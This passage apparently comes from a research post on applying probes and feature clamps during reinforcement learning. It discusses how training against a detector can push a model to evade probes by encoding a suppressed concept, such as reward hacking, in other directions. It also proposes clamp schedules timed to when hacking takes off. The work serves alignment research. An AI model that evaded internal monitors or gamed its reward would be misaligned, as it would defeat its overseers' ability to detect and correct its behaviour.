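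In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one reader expected RL to be worse than a direct gradient because it might teach a model to avoid many probes at once. The same reader noted that a reward model is much like a probe on the last layer, and that developers have long trained against reward models. The evidence doesn't settle whether RL is worse. In Goodfire's experiments, the direct gradient did more damage to the original probe, but Wong and colleagues found that a penalty alone could also do some damage.

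A clamp doesn't score answers, so it gives no direct reward for evading a detector. But as in supervised fine-tuning, a downward clamp can still create pressure to encode the concept in other directions. Fel and colleagues analysed this pressure in a small linear model with a fixed projection. In that model, a new encoding of the removed feature immediately starts to grow along the directions that the output already reads, and it grows faster the more the feature would reduce the remaining error. In an image classifier, they were able to track this movement by recomputing the direction every 50 steps. In RL, a downward clamp on hacking would create the same pressure for as long as hacks get more reward than honest attempts. An upward clamp should create less pressure, because the clamped model already gets the reward.

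### Timing in reinforcement learning

No published study seems to vary when a feature clamp starts or ends during RL. Chen and colleagues compared different directions, layers and ways of applying a vector, but not different schedules. In their RL experiments, they also used the vector to adjust the advantages of wrong answers, without changing the activations. Zhang and colleagues came slightly closer by applying one fixed vector to models saved at different stages of training. At least that vector continued to make answers more expert as the weights changed.

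Such a study could begin with clamps timed to Wu and Tang's phases. A downward clamp released at step 25 would end just as successful hacking usually takes off, so it might protect the model only while its hacks were failing anyway. A clamp from step 10 to step 100 would cover the start of the rebound and give the model more time to learn to solve problems. Since the rebound depends on how much reward honest attempts earn, releasing the clamp when the model's success rate reaches a certain level may work better than releasing it after a fixed number of steps.
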